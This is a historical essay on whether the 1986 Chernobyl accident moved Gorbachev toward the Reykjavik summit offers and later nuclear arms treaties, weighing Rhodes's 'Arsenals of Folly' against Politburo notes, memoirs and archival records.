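# Chernobyl, Gorbachev and the Reykjavik summit: did a nuclear disaster lead to arms reductions?

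## The accident, the summit and Rhodes's argument

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Less than six months later, on 11 and 12 October, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the American president Ronald Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. They left without a deal, but two later treaties cut both countries' arsenals deeply.

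*Arsenals of Folly* (2007), a history of the nuclear arms race by the American historian Richard Rhodes, opens with the burning reactor and builds towards the Reykjavik summit. Several reviewers concluded from it that the accident had pushed Gorbachev towards disarmament. Whether this is true matters to historians of the Cold War and to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence, some of whom expect that a frightening accident could lead rival powers to cooperate.

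### The accident

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design built around a huge block of graphite drilled with channels for uranium fuel and cooling water. Graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. In the early hours of 26 April, the power of Reactor Number Four surged out of control. By Rhodes's account, it rose in four seconds from 7 percent of the rated maximum to about a hundred times that maximum, and the cooling water flashed to steam. Two explosions tore off the reactor's two-million-pound lid and threw fuel and graphite half a mile into the air. The remaining graphite caught fire. A containment structure like those around Western power reactors would probably have held the explosions in, but RBMK reactors had none. At least thirteen serious accidents had already happened at Soviet power reactors, and officials had kept them secret even from the industry's operators.

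About half of the ejected radioactive material fell within two miles of the building. The wind carried the finest particles towards Minsk and on across the Baltic to Finland and Sweden. Gorbachev called an emergency meeting of the Politburo, the committee of Communist Party leaders that governed the country. By noon on Saturday it had appointed a commission of inquiry, but the public heard nothing. Physicists at a nuclear institute outside Minsk, two hundred miles from the plant, found radiation in people's hair and on the grass, and at first suspected a leak from their own reactor. News broke only on 28 April, when monitors at the Forsmark power station in Sweden picked up the fallout, according to The Cipher Brief. The Soviet government then admitted the accident in a notice a few sentences long.

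By that time the authorities had emptied Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people where the plant's workers lived. Over the following weeks they cleared a thirty-kilometre zone around the reactor. Many others left without orders. In *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, published by Aspects of History, the historian Vladislav Zubok describes hundreds of thousands of people fleeing Kiev. The Politburo papers collected in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show the official response moving from cover-up to shock and then to mobilisation. The leadership was still arguing over the causes in July.

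### Gorbachev and the two arsenals

Gorbachev had been in office for thirteen months when the Chernobyl accident happened. He came to power in March 1985 at 54. According to a 2011 presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, he was the youngest member of the Politburo by five years. His field was agriculture, and Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, calls him a nuclear neophyte, unlike Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev.

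Gorbachev inherited an enormous nuclear arsenal. Rhodes's book, as quoted in *Of Nukes and Neocons* (Matthews, 2007), puts the world's stockpile in 1985 at about 50,000 bombs and warheads, with the explosive force of 1.5 million Hiroshima bombs. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026), the physicist Frank von Hippel puts the two superpowers' combined stockpile at about 60,000 at its peak in 1986. Of these, about 12,000 were American strategic warheads and about 10,000 were Soviet ones, carried on long-range weapons that could strike the other country's territory.

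Gorbachev had begun trying to reduce nuclear arsenals well before the accident. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. On 15 January 1986 he published a plan, drafted largely by the Soviet General Staff, to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. As von Hippel summarises it, the plan would first have halved the superpowers' strategic weapons, then removed their medium-range missiles from Europe, and ended all nuclear testing along the way. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, sent the plan to Reagan and wrote in an accompanying note that it contained many serious problems but would raise hopes for the president's own vision of a world without nuclear weapons.

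Reagan did have such a vision, and he had tied it to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme for a partly space-based defence against ballistic missiles. He announced SDI in March 1983, and the negotiations on strategic weapons then stalled. When he and Gorbachev first met, at Geneva in November 1985, they agreed that a nuclear war could not be won, but they argued about SDI without reaching agreement.

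### The two days at Reykjavik

Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik summit in a letter to Reagan dated 15 September 1986, suggesting that they meet briefly and alone in Iceland or London (quoted in History News Network, 2006). Note-takers from both delegations recorded the talks, and *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) brings together the American and Soviet records, so the bargaining is unusually easy to follow.

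Gorbachev opened on the Saturday by offering to cut strategic weapons by half, including the heavy Soviet land-based missiles that most worried American planners. He also offered to remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), such as the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II, from Europe. He no longer insisted on counting British and French missiles against the American total. In return, he wanted both sides to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That treaty, signed in 1972, limited defences against ballistic missiles and so restricted SDI.

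That evening Reagan met his advisers at the American embassy and, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, gave instructions for a night session of arms experts. The group, led by the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, worked until morning. It defined the proposed halving of arsenals as a limit for each side of 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. On Sunday morning the two leaders also settled most of the INF question. Neither side would keep any INF missiles in Europe, and each would keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States.

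The ABM Treaty remained unresolved. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the last session records that Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, spent an hour on the wording before the leaders sat down, and that the leaders then talked from 3.25 until 6.50 with an hour's break. Both drafts would have kept the ABM Treaty in force for ten years and halved strategic weapons in the first five. For the second five years, the Americans proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles, which would have left bombers and cruise missiles, in which the United States was strong. The Soviet draft would have eliminated all strategic weapons. While the leaders argued over this difference, Reagan said he would be content to get rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do that.

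The talks broke down over the word "laboratory" in the Soviet draft, which would have restricted American tests of the space components of a missile defence to the laboratory for the ten years. Reagan would not accept this. Walker's interview with the historian, *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, explores each side's reasoning. Reagan distrusted treaties that came without a guarantee, and liked to point out that nobody threw away their gas masks after the ban on poison gas. The Soviets worried that SDI would matter more as the cuts got deeper. No shield could stop thousands of warheads, but once each side was down to ten or five, even a poor shield might stop the few that survived a first strike, and the country behind it could then attack without fear of retaliation. Rhodes adds that the Politburo had made the limit on testing in space a condition of any deal.

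Reagan came close to giving way. In Rhodes's account, given at the Carnegie Council in New York in November 2007, the president asked his advisers in turn, and all except Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told him to take the offer and settle the ten-year question later. Perle told him that the limit would destroy SDI. Gorbachev may be partly to blame. The historian Timothy Naftali, in The New York Sun's *Reviving the Great Man Theory*, argues that Gorbachev overestimated how much the ABM Treaty hindered SDI testing, and so insisted on a restriction that he could have loosened.

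The world was less close to abolishing nuclear weapons that afternoon than it may seem. The two leaders had agreed on the goal only aloud, with no text, and it needed the consent of other nuclear powers. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified by the idea. The documents, as History News Network reported on their release, suggest that a deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither government had yet developed. The 6,000-warhead ceiling and the INF numbers were much more solid, because experts had worked them out and both sides could accept them.

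### The treaties that followed

Gorbachev told journalists within the hour that the meeting was a beginning and not a failure. He was right, though he first had to give up his main condition. His technical advisers Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI. According to von Hippel, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, reinforced their argument in February 1987 by calling SDI "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. At the end of that month Gorbachev separated INF from the dispute over SDI.

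The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, went further than the Reykjavik bargain. It eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles worldwide, along with shorter-range ones down to 500 kilometres, and allowed each side to send inspectors onto the other's territory. The two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles. START, the treaty on strategic weapons, was not signed until July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, the figure that Nitze and Akhromeyev's group had agreed on overnight at Reykjavik, although its counting rules allowed the real totals to be higher. By 2018, after further agreements, the combined American and Russian stockpile had fallen to about 8,000 warheads. In *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, the State Department's documentary history, Wilson credits the leaders at Reykjavik with driving both negotiations forward. The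 fact that START adopted the summit's 6,000-warhead limit five years later is good evidence that he is right.

### What Rhodes claims about Chernobyl

How strongly Rhodes ties all this to the reactor is less clear than some reviewers suggest. Matthews wrote that the explosion "propelled" Gorbachev toward nuclear disarmament and was a major force in driving him to the negotiating table. The Week's *Arsenals of Folly*, a digest of reviews, says Chernobyl was "apparently" Gorbachev's moral wake-up call. A reader on LibraryThing's *Arsenals of Folly* page took the book to say that the accident convinced the Soviet leadership of the dangers of nuclear weapons. But two arms control specialists, John Newhouse in Arms Control Today's *A Somber Trip Down Memory Lane* and Jonathan Schell in The Nation's *A Colder War*, discuss the book's portrait of Gorbachev at length and never mention the accident,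 so they evidently didn't need it to retell the argument.

The opening pages of the book support the more cautious reading. Rhodes introduces Gorbachev through his plans for economic reform. He writes that the military-industrial complex consumed at least 40 percent of the state budget and headed Gorbachev's list for cutbacks, and he presents the January 1986 disarmament plan as part of that effort. He then returns to the reactor, writing that 1986 had seemed a year of immense possibility and "Now a disaster loomed, of consequences yet unknown". He does not describe the accident in these pages as a cause of anything Gorbachev later offered.

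Other passages come closer to linking the accident to arms reductions. The book compares the fallout to that of a twelve-megaton nuclear explosion, which encourages readers to see the accident as a small sample of nuclear war. It also quotes Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying after a visit to Moscow that only big accidents move governments to act. But Blix was talking about agreements to share radiation readings and cooperate on reactor safety, not missiles. The book makes a somewhat odd claim about the accident's effect on Reagan rather than Gorbachev. It reports that Reagan added Chernobyl to his list of biblical portents after hearing that the name meant "wormwood", the star that falls to earth in the Book of Revelation.

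In the Carnegie Council lecture, given within weeks of publication, Rhodes traced Gorbachev's readiness for Reykjavik to his time running Soviet agriculture, when he wanted to know why so rich a country could not feed itself. He found that the military had always written its own budget and that no leader had ever questioned it. To cut that budget, he had to ask whether the threat used to justify it was real, and his travels in Western Europe and Canada had persuaded him that countries with so much to lose would not start a war. So he began turning away officials who came to him with new weapons. During the questions, Rhodes added the idea of common security, which holds that a state is secure only when its adversary is secure too. He said this was what Gorbachev "brought to the table at Reykjavik".

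Chernobyl does not come up in the talk or in the long exchange with the audience afterwards. The omission may not mean much, since this was a breakfast lecture and Rhodes told his listeners that there was much more in the book. Still, he was explaining Gorbachev's motives, which the accident is supposed to explain, and his explanation was complete without it. He gave Walker much the same explanation years later, citing the failing food supply, the vast expense of the Cold War, and nuclear weapons as the place to start. The book's closing words also rest on common security. It seems that Chernobyl gives *Arsenals of Folly* its opening and much of its dread, but that the argument about Gorbachev's motives can stand without it.

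The causal claim is still worth testing, because Rhodes may have understated it. It combines three smaller claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

- **The accident changed Gorbachev's beliefs.** He would have to have thought something about nuclear weapons after April 1986 that he had not thought before, or held it with much more force. Private records from that summer are the best place to look, because by then he had public reasons to invoke the disaster.
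- **The changed beliefs altered his offers.** Here the January 1986 plan is the obstacle. It already contained the halving of strategic weapons, the removal of INF from Europe and the goal of abolition. What Gorbachev added in October was speed and flexibility: strategic weapons gone by 1996, firm ceilings, heavy missiles included. Only these additions are left for the accident to explain.
- **The altered offers led to the cuts.** The 6,000-warhead ceiling speaks for this, since it passed from Reykjavik into START. The INF Treaty is a less tidy case, because Gorbachev got it only by dropping the demand on SDI that he had refused to drop in Iceland.

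## How Chernobyl could have moved Gorbachev, and what the records show

The accident could have changed Gorbachev's thinking in four ways. It could have shown him on a small scale what nuclear war would do, destroyed his trust in the people who built Soviet reactors and warheads, made secrecy harder to defend, or given him an argument to use on the public. Later memoirs, interviews and anniversary articles give the accident a larger role than the notes taken in the summer of 1986 do. The note-takers didn't know how the year would end, while the later accounts came from men who regarded disarmament as one of their great achievements.

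### A small sample of nuclear war

Gorbachev compared the accident with nuclear war in his first public statement on it, the television address of 14 May (Gorbachev 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*). He said the accident had shown once again what an abyss would open if nuclear war came, and that the world's arsenals held thousands upon thousands of catastrophes far worse than Chernobyl. But he presented this as confirmation of what he already thought. He told viewers that the accident had strengthened the leadership's conviction that the foreign policy adopted at the party congress in February was correct.

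His private remarks are a better test. On 3 July the Politburo held an angry session on the causes of the accident, and Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, took notes. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) quotes Gorbachev calling the accident "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction". The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, had made much the same comparison earlier in the session. At another Politburo session, according to a National Security Archive summary, Gorbachev said that one or two such accidents would be worse for the country than total nuclear war.

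Gorbachev did make the comparison in private, but the lesson he drew from it in July was about reactors. He said that nuclear power stations were more dangerous than any military installation, that the Soviet Union should ban the RBMK design, and that several officials should lose their jobs. In Chernyaev's notes, nobody mentions missiles in connection with the talks with the Americans. The meeting was about a power station, so that absence proves little, but the notes can't support the claim that the accident changed his view of the arsenals.

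His later testimony goes much further. In *Turning Point at Chernobyl*, an article for the twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev (2006) wrote that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else" and made it much easier to imagine a nuclear bomb exploding. Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, recalled that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes" (quoted in Zubok's Boston Review essay). But two other recollections in the same essay suggest that Chernobyl mattered less. Gorbachev said in 1994 that when he took charge of the nuclear button, a year before the accident, he already knew that a thousandth of the arsenal could destroy all life on earth. He also knew of the report on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet. Shevardnadze told Zubok in 1999 that disarmament had seemed mandatory because of warnings from leading scientists.

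If these memories are accurate, Gorbachev already knew before the accident what Chernobyl could have taught him about nuclear war. The accident may have made that knowledge more vivid, which can matter a great deal to a politician, but the evidence for this is mainly his own account, given twenty years later.

Rhodes and Gorbachev both compared the accident with nuclear weapons, but their figures look incompatible. Rhodes equates its fallout with that of a twelve-megaton explosion. Gorbachev, citing unnamed experts, wrote that one SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls. If both were measuring the same thing, a single missile would carry 1,200 megatons. By common Western estimates, the usual SS-18 of the 1980s carried ten warheads of at least half a megaton each, or at least 5 megatons in total, and a version with one very large warhead carried about 20. On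 Rhodes's scale, an SS-18 therefore equals roughly 0.4 to 1.7 Chernobyls.

Rhodes's figure of twelve megatons is close to an estimate based on lasting contamination. The reactor released about 85 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137, which has a half-life of thirty years and does much to keep land unusable. A megaton of nuclear fission produces about 6 petabecquerels of it, so the release was equivalent to that from about 14 megatons.

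Gorbachev's figure works better as a measure of total radioactivity soon after the event. Fresh bomb debris is full of short-lived isotopes. In a reactor, most of these decay long before anything can escape. If an SS-18 delivers 5 megatons, half of it from fission, its debris a day after the explosions would be very roughly a hundred times as radioactive as everything that escaped from Chernobyl. Most of that radioactivity would be gone within weeks, so both figures can be about right, Gorbachev's for the first day and the other for the following decades. Neither includes blast and fire, which would cause most of the deaths in an attack on cities.

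### Trust in the nuclear establishment

The notes of 3 July are much better evidence of a loss of trust. Gorbachev's main targets were the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name hid its responsibility for the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, and the scientists around it. The ministry's head, Efim Slavsky, and the president of the Academy of Sciences, Anatoly Aleksandrov, were in their eighties. Zubok, in Aspects of History, describes them as builders of both the Soviet nuclear arsenal and the nuclear power industry.

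Slavsky's deputy, Meshkov, told the Politburo that the reactors were safe if operators kept strictly to the rules. Gorbachev replied that the evidence supported only one conclusion, to ban them. He said there had been 104 accidents at the Chernobyl station in the previous five-year plan, and asked whether this had worried anyone. A senior scientist, Dollezhal, had warned about building nuclear stations in populated areas, and officials had humiliated him in front of foreign journalists. Shasharin, an energy ministry official, was asked whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. He said yes, "but you will not find it in the papers". According to Chernyaev, Gorbachev complained that the experts had always insisted everything was under control and had expected the leadership to look up to them "as if [they] were gods".

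Some of this suspicion extended to the weapons. Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, said that there were problems on the military side too and that the party needed to get involved. Sokolov reported that an inspection had found radiation problems on submarines and that warhead storage was in poor condition. These complaints were about safety and supervision, but nobody concluded that the country had too many warheads.

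Gorbachev's memoirs are the source for the claim that he went from distrusting reactor builders to distrusting the case for the arms race. Budjeryn (2019), in *Chernobyl’s Effects Go Far Beyond What You’re Seeing on HBO*, summarises them as saying that the faulty reactor design deepened his distrust of the whole military-industrial complex, including its technical boasts and its ability to keep up with the United States. Some of this distrust predated the accident. On 24 March, a month before it, Gorbachev had told a small meeting that the leadership must stop ruining the country through defence, as the Gorbachev Foundation's *Узкое совещание у М.С. Горбачева по поводу выхода из моратория* (1986) records.

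Gorbachev also still talked like a defender of Soviet military power after the accident. In *У переломной черты*, a speech to a closed meeting of ambassadors and Foreign Ministry officials on 28 May, Gorbachev (1986) said that the country must learn to spend no more on defence than it needed. But he also said that its security must not suffer by one iota, and that strategic parity was at stake in judging SDI. Zubok reads the speech as a sign that Gorbachev no longer thought parity enough to guarantee peace. That reading is possible, but the speech hardly shows a break with the generals.

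Gorbachev's behaviour suggests Chernobyl's influence more than his words do. According to Boston Review, he dropped the demand to count British and French nuclear forces without consulting the military. Watching his experts defend a bad reactor might well have led him to do that, but so might a distrust of them that dated from March, before the accident.

### Secrecy and on-site inspection

Soviet secrecy misled the Soviet leadership too. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the energy ministry's first report to the Politburo stated that the fire was out by 3.30 a.m., the core was cooling and no one needed to be evacuated. When the Politburo met on 28 April, Medvedev (1986), a party official who kept notes, found the information alarming but scanty. It also turned out to give a false idea of the disaster's scale.

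On 3 July, Gorbachev said that openness would be a great victory and that the government should tell the socialist countries, the IAEA and the world public everything that was not "a specifically military issue". That exception weakens the case for linking the accident to arms control, since on-site inspection means letting foreigners into military sites.

The government broke even the narrower promise. Five days later, officials drew up a list of facts about the accident to be classified. Cal State LA's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*, a collection of documents assembled by students, includes excerpts from the list, starting with any information that revealed the accident's true causes. In August a Soviet delegation gave the IAEA in Vienna a detailed report. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) found that the authorities never released this report to the Soviet public and held most of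 the following year's legal proceedings in secret. This secrecy is also a reason to be careful with Gorbachev's memory, because he insisted in his 2006 article that "we had nothing to hide".

Still, the Soviet government was telling foreigners more than it told its own citizens, and openness with foreigners is what matters for arms control. The first test came in Stockholm, where thirty-five states from Europe and North America had been negotiating since 1984 on ways to reduce the risk of surprise attack. Their agreement of September 1986 required advance notice of large military exercises and let states send inspectors to check. Zubok writes in Boston Review that this was the first time the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in an arms control agreement. He attributes the change to Gorbachev's determination to achieve a breakthrough immediately after Chernobyl, and adds that accepting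 inspections later proved essential for carrying out the INF Treaty.

The timing fits, and this effect of the accident would be valuable because of its link to the INF Treaty. But the January 1986 plan had already accepted on-site inspection in principle, three months before the reactor exploded. The remaining obstacle was the military. Zubok writes that Marshal Akhromeyev and other commanders resisted inspections until the political leadership used military and party discipline against them, so the accident had evidently not persuaded them.

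Chernobyl may have made Gorbachev readier to overrule them, but his speech of 28 May suggests a simpler motive, impatience with long negotiations. He complained to his diplomats that some talks had gone on for years or even decades without anyone worrying, and said that persistence must not turn into the senseless stubbornness that would earn Soviet negotiators the name "Mister No". He did not connect the reactor with the inspection of military sites in that speech or on 3 July. The case for Chernobyl's influence at Stockholm rests on the order of events and on a historian's later judgement.

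### A public argument for disarmament

The evidence from 1986 best supports a more practical effect, that Gorbachev saw public alarm over Chernobyl as useful to Soviet policy. In the same closed speech of 28 May, he called the accident a tragedy and told the diplomats to turn that alarm in an anti-war direction, to the benefit of Soviet policy. "This is the task now," he said. He asked what there was to say about nuclear weapons if the peaceful atom carried such risks. Zubok argues that the catastrophe led Soviet leaders for the first time to see disarmament as a moral duty, independent of political calculation. Gorbachev may well have felt such a duty, but a month after the explosion he was still weighing the political benefits.

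In the last part of his television address on 14 May, Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He also repeated his offer to meet Reagan without delay, in any willing European capital or in Hiroshima, to agree on a test ban. *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986) quotes a Western diplomat who called this "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage" and said that the accident and the moratorium were unrelated.

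The testing moratorium is the one Soviet policy that visibly changed course around the accident, so the diplomat judged too quickly. At the meeting of 24 March, Gorbachev said that American testing was forcing him to end the moratorium. He planned to announce on television that the Soviet Union was leaving it, hold off from testing for a while, and offer to return to it if the Americans stopped testing. Seven weeks later, after the Chernobyl accident, he extended it. In August he extended it again, to 1 January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

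FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign media, saw hints that the moratorium worried the Soviet military, and noted that a senior party official had called it a "risky step". The accident probably helped Gorbachev to accept that risk, since he told viewers that the decision came at a time of heightened attention to nuclear questions. Other pressures also favoured the moratorium. In March, before the accident, he had spoken of the enormous wave of support for it around the world, and the historian Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits the international disarmament movement with its continuation.

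The accident gave Gorbachev a new argument for cutting weapons as well as pausing tests, but it did not immediately change the cuts he proposed. On 15 May, the day after the address, Soviet negotiators in Geneva called a special meeting to present a new draft treaty on INF. The Defense Intelligence Agency, in a paper from the Reagan Library's *Chernobyl* folder, judged the draft only a formal repackaging of the January 1986 plan.

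Zubok believes that Gorbachev tried out another version of the argument on Richard Nixon, the former American president, who visited Moscow in July. Gorbachev said that a country would gain nothing by arming while the other did nothing, because the weaker side could still set off all its nuclear devices on its own territory. That would be suicide for the weaker side and slow death for its enemy. This argument undermined the idea of nuclear superiority, and it was no longer abstract, because fallout from Ukraine had reached Sweden that spring.

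The wording comes from a memoir that Chernyaev published in 1993. In the Soviet record of the conversation, the Gorbachev Foundation's *Беседа М.С. Горбачева с бывшим президентом США Р. Никсоном* (1986), the two men spend much of their time on SDI and the timing of the next summit. Gorbachev lists what he has done for disarmament since Geneva, starting with the moratorium and the January 1986 plan, and leaves out the accident. He does tell Nixon that a summit that produced only handshakes would be a colossal failure, because the leaders would look incapable of answering the questions that worried the world. This helps to explain his offers in October. By encouraging the public to fear nuclear weapons, he had made an empty summit more embarrassing for himself. Chernobyl could plausibly have affected the Reykjavik offers in this way, though he never spelled it out to Nixon.

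### The effect on Washington

The accident could also have made a deal less likely. Carol Williams, then an Associated Press correspondent in Moscow, argues in Post Alley's *Forty Years Ago this week* (2026) that Soviet bungling and secrecy strengthened American neoconservatives' belief that Moscow could not be trusted to disarm. She says this helped end the chance of abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik.

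American documents from the first weeks support part of this. An intelligence paper of 29 April, also in the Reagan Library folder, predicted that the failure to warn neighbouring countries would "noticeably dull Soviet persuasiveness" in negotiations of every kind, including arms control. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency called the accident a temporary setback to Gorbachev's effort to make the United States more receptive to his arms proposals by dividing it from its allies. American analysts had also stopped believing what Soviet officials said. One memo in the National Security Archive collection reports that the entire intelligence community thought the official figure of two deaths "preposterous", although two people had in fact died on the first day.

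But the State Department also warned, in a strategy memo of 3 May excerpted by Cal State LA, that public opinion might press the United States even harder than the Soviet Union for concessions on nuclear arms. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, expected a surge of anti-nuclear feeling unless Washington acted quickly to lead opinion. He advised against exploiting the disaster too much, since this could corner Gorbachev in later negotiations, and in the same memo sketched an American plan for eliminating nuclear weapons. In public the White House was fairly mild. In its reply to Gorbachev's 14 May address, kept by the Reagan Library (1986), it objected to his "unfounded charges" but renewed the offer of help and welcomed his proposals on reactor safety.

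The accident damaged Soviet credibility but did not obviously harden American terms. Opponents of a deal may have found it a useful example, but the Reykjavik summit broke down over SDI, which Reagan had committed to three years before the accident. Williams concedes that it may be "delusional" to think either superpower would have given up its nuclear deterrent if Chernobyl had never happened.

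## Other explanations of Gorbachev's turn to deep cuts

The January 1986 plan is the biggest problem for the view that Chernobyl led to the deep cuts. Gorbachev published it three months before the accident, and the General Staff had been working on it since the spring of 1985. But the officers who wrote the plan didn't expect to have to carry it out, so its date doesn't rule out Chernobyl's influence.

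### Why the General Staff proposed abolition

In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton trace the plan to Marshal Akhromeyev and a small group of his officers. Akhromeyev told Georgy Kornienko, the deputy foreign minister, about it soon after Gorbachev came to power, and they had a draft more or less ready by the middle of 1985. They held it back until the leadership seemed likely to accept it, after the Geneva summit in November, where Gorbachev discovered that Reagan also wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. At the end of the year, a general took the draft to Gorbachev, who was on holiday.

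The officers had military reasons for proposing abolition. Soviet doctrine called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. So more than a decade before Chernobyl, Soviet planners knew that radiation would make a nuclear war in Europe impossible to fight. Abolition would restore the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, which nuclear weapons would make useless. It would also remove the Pershing II, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple".

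Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, says the drafters put the chances of the Americans agreeing close to zero and hoped to gain a stronger bargaining position and some propaganda value. Another general recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet side could make full use of its conventional forces.

Gorbachev seems to have meant the plan more seriously. Grachev believes Gorbachev saw a chance to revive the stalled talks, and that by adopting the plan he "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts. Although Chernyaev dismissed the plan in his memoirs as mainly propaganda by the military, he wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev really seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs". On 4 April, three weeks before the accident, Gorbachev asked visiting American congressmen why, if this was propaganda, nobody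 would "catch Gorbachev at his word".

Chernobyl therefore did not start the policy, but it could help explain how a plan its drafters expected the Americans to refuse became, by October, an offer the Americans nearly accepted.

### What changed between January and October

Holloway, in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, publishes four Soviet papers from the weeks before the summit and compares them with Chernyaev's recollections. Gorbachev thought of the meeting in August, while on holiday in the Crimea, because the Geneva negotiations were moving so slowly. A few days before he left for Iceland, the Politburo considered draft instructions by Akhromeyev, Kornienko and a third official.

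The paper that seems to match this draft was cautious. It accepted a limit of 7,500 strategic warheads, put off a full halving for ten to fifteen years, and preferred to keep 100 INF warheads in Europe. Gorbachev wanted to stun Reagan with daring proposals, and Chernyaev told him the paper would not do that. Gorbachev rejected the paper and adopted most of Chernyaev's suggestions.

The table compares the January plan with what Gorbachev offered in October, including what he conceded at the summit.

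| Term | January 1986 plan | October 1986 offer | Likeliest reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic weapons | Halve them in five to eight years, to 6,000 warheads each | Halve them in five years, to 6,000 warheads each | Little change |
| Heavy missiles | No specific promise | Included by name in the halving | A long-standing American concern |
| INF in Europe | Eliminate them | Eliminate them | No change |
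| INF in Asia | Outside the first stage | 100 Soviet warheads, matched by 100 in the United States | An American demand |
| British and French forces | No increase | Left out altogether | Getting rid of the Pershing II |
| Space weapons | A complete ban | Ten years of the ABM Treaty, with SDI testing only in laboratories | The American idea of a fixed period |
| Nuclear tests | Stop at once | Negotiate towards a ban | American refusal to stop testing |
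| On-site inspection | Accepted | Accepted, in broader terms | Little change |
| End point | No nuclear weapons by 2000 | No strategic weapons by 1996 | Bargaining on the last afternoon |

Even the ceiling of 6,000 warheads was in the January plan. That ceiling used a wider definition of strategic weapons, which, as von Hippel notes, included sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles.

Gorbachev gave way on British and French forces in steps. Diplomats quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Not all smokescreen, propaganda* noticed in January that he seemed to have abandoned the claim that the SS-20s were there to counter British and French weapons. He then asked only that the two countries not add to their forces, and by October he had dropped that request. The cautious draft would also have dropped it, but only if the Soviet Union kept its 100 warheads in Europe. The drafters calculated that without them NATO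 would have a two-to-one advantage in medium-range nuclear weapons there by 1995.

Zubok's statement that Gorbachev acted without consulting the military looks too strong. The defence minister, Sokolov, was among those who signed the paper of 5 October containing the concession. Gorbachev seems to have overruled his experts after hearing their objections. His anger at the nuclear establishment that summer may have made this easier, so Chernobyl may have played some part. But he wanted the removal of the Pershing II in exchange, and he had feared that missile since long before the accident. According to Boston Review, a group of Soviet specialists had proposed giving up all the SS-20s for the same purpose that summer, and he had promised them his support.

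The Chernobyl accident has no obvious connection to heavy missiles. Gorbachev named them because he wanted an agreement and knew what the Americans would ask for.

The January plan had already accepted inspection. In his letter to Reagan of 14 January, held by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev even offered to agree on any further measures. Reagan welcomed this in February (Reagan 1986, *Letter from Reagan to Gorbachev*).

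The change on nuclear tests is the hardest to explain by Chernobyl. The testing moratorium was the policy that the accident had most visibly affected, yet in October Gorbachev asked for less on testing than he had in January. About five months after the reactor exploded, one of the papers that Holloway prints, which bears the names of Sokolov and the reformer Alexander Yakovlev, even reserved the right to one or two "peaceful" nuclear explosions a year, for example to get more oil out of the ground. None of the four papers mentions Chernobyl, though negotiating papers had little reason to. The pattern of the concessions is stronger evidence against the Chernobyl explanation, because Gorbachev moved furthest on the points that mattered to Washington, and those had little to do with the accident.

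### Economic strain

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth are the best-known defenders of the view that economic decline pushed the Soviet Union out of the arms race. The best evidence for this view is Gorbachev's own explanation of his Reykjavik offers, which he gave in private days before the summit, while summing up a Politburo discussion. He said that the Soviet Union would be drawn into a race "beyond our strength" and would lose it, because it was already at the limit of what it could do. He expected Japan and West Germany to add their resources to America's, and said that the pressure on the Soviet economy would be "unbelievable".

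Naftali takes a similar view in his review of Rhodes for The New York Sun. He calls the book's account of the accident captivating, but he attributes Gorbachev's decision to end the rivalry with America more to "recognition of the weakness of the Soviet system" than to fear of America. He points out that as late as the 1970s the country could hardly feed its people, and less than half of the countryside had paved roads. Gorbachev had run Soviet agriculture, so he knew about this weakness before Chernobyl, even if the accident also exposed it.

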